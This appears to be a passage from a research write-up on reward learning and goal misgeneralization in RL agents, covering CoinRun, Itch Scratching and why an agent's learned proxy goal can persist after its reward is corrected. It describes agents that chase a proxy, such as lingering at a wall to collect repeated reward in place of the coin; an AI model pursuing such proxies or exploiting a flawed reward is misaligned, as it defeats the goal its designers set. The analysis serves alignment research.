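Armstrong and colleagues define the wall reward as 1 when the agent *first* reaches the right-hand end. Their reward models received only two consecutive images and the latest action, which can show that the agent is at the wall but not whether it has been there before.

A learned wall reward might therefore give reward at every step the agent spends at the wall. With $\gamma=0.999$ and a reward of 1 per step, staying for 500 steps would yield a discounted return of about 394, compared with 1 for only rewarding arrival. An agent that maximized the average of the two rewards would then have little reason to go back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues do not report whether their wall reward had this flaw. The coin reward avoids it because touching the coin ends the level.

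Itch Scratching depends on the past in a more complicated way. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the target far enough from its previous point of contact and does not press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the reward model the necessary information about the previous step, but the agent still failed to scratch. More comparisons and a larger network did not fix this. Performance improved greatly when they added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

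That remedy worked, but it required someone to know which past event mattered. In some games the screen already shows the relevant information. Keys and Chests, for example, displays the collected keys, so a reward model can detect whether the character can open a chest. For CoinRun, a developer could add a mark to the screen once the character has reached the wall, much as Armstrong and colleagues added a bar for the latest action. A reward model with memory could perhaps learn which past events matter without a developer specifying them. Neither change has been tested with diversified rewards.

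### An old goal can survive a corrected reward

Choosing the right head corrects the reward, but the agent's network changes only through further training. That training depends on the agent's current behavior, so if the agent never touches a coin, even a perfect coin head gives it no reward to learn from.

CoinRun is an easy case because agents often get the coin by accident. At 200 steps per level, 100,000 steps cover 500 levels. An agent that gets the coin in 59% of levels would collect about 295 coin rewards even without improving. In a game where agents succeeded by accident in 1% of levels, it would collect about five.

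The critic can also slow the change. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several learning algorithms, starting with higher value estimates has the same effect on every update as adding a shaping reward. A critic that already values the wall might therefore act like a temporary bonus for approaching it. The bonus would not change which policy is best, but its influence could outlast a short training run. The comparison is only suggestive for CoinRun, because the proof concerns agents that choose actions from value estimates, while these agents use a separate actor.

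Retraining the critic might not be enough either, because the actor and critic in the original CoinRun agents had learned different proxies. In a more recent maze study, agents trained on one goal and then another still assigned value to features of the first goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, continuing to train on the chosen reward in levels where the coin and the wall are apart. A developer could also restart the critic from neutral estimates, or begin some episodes close to the coin so that the agent reaches it more often. These additions are untested for diversified rewards, and restarting the critic could temporarily worsen the agent's play.
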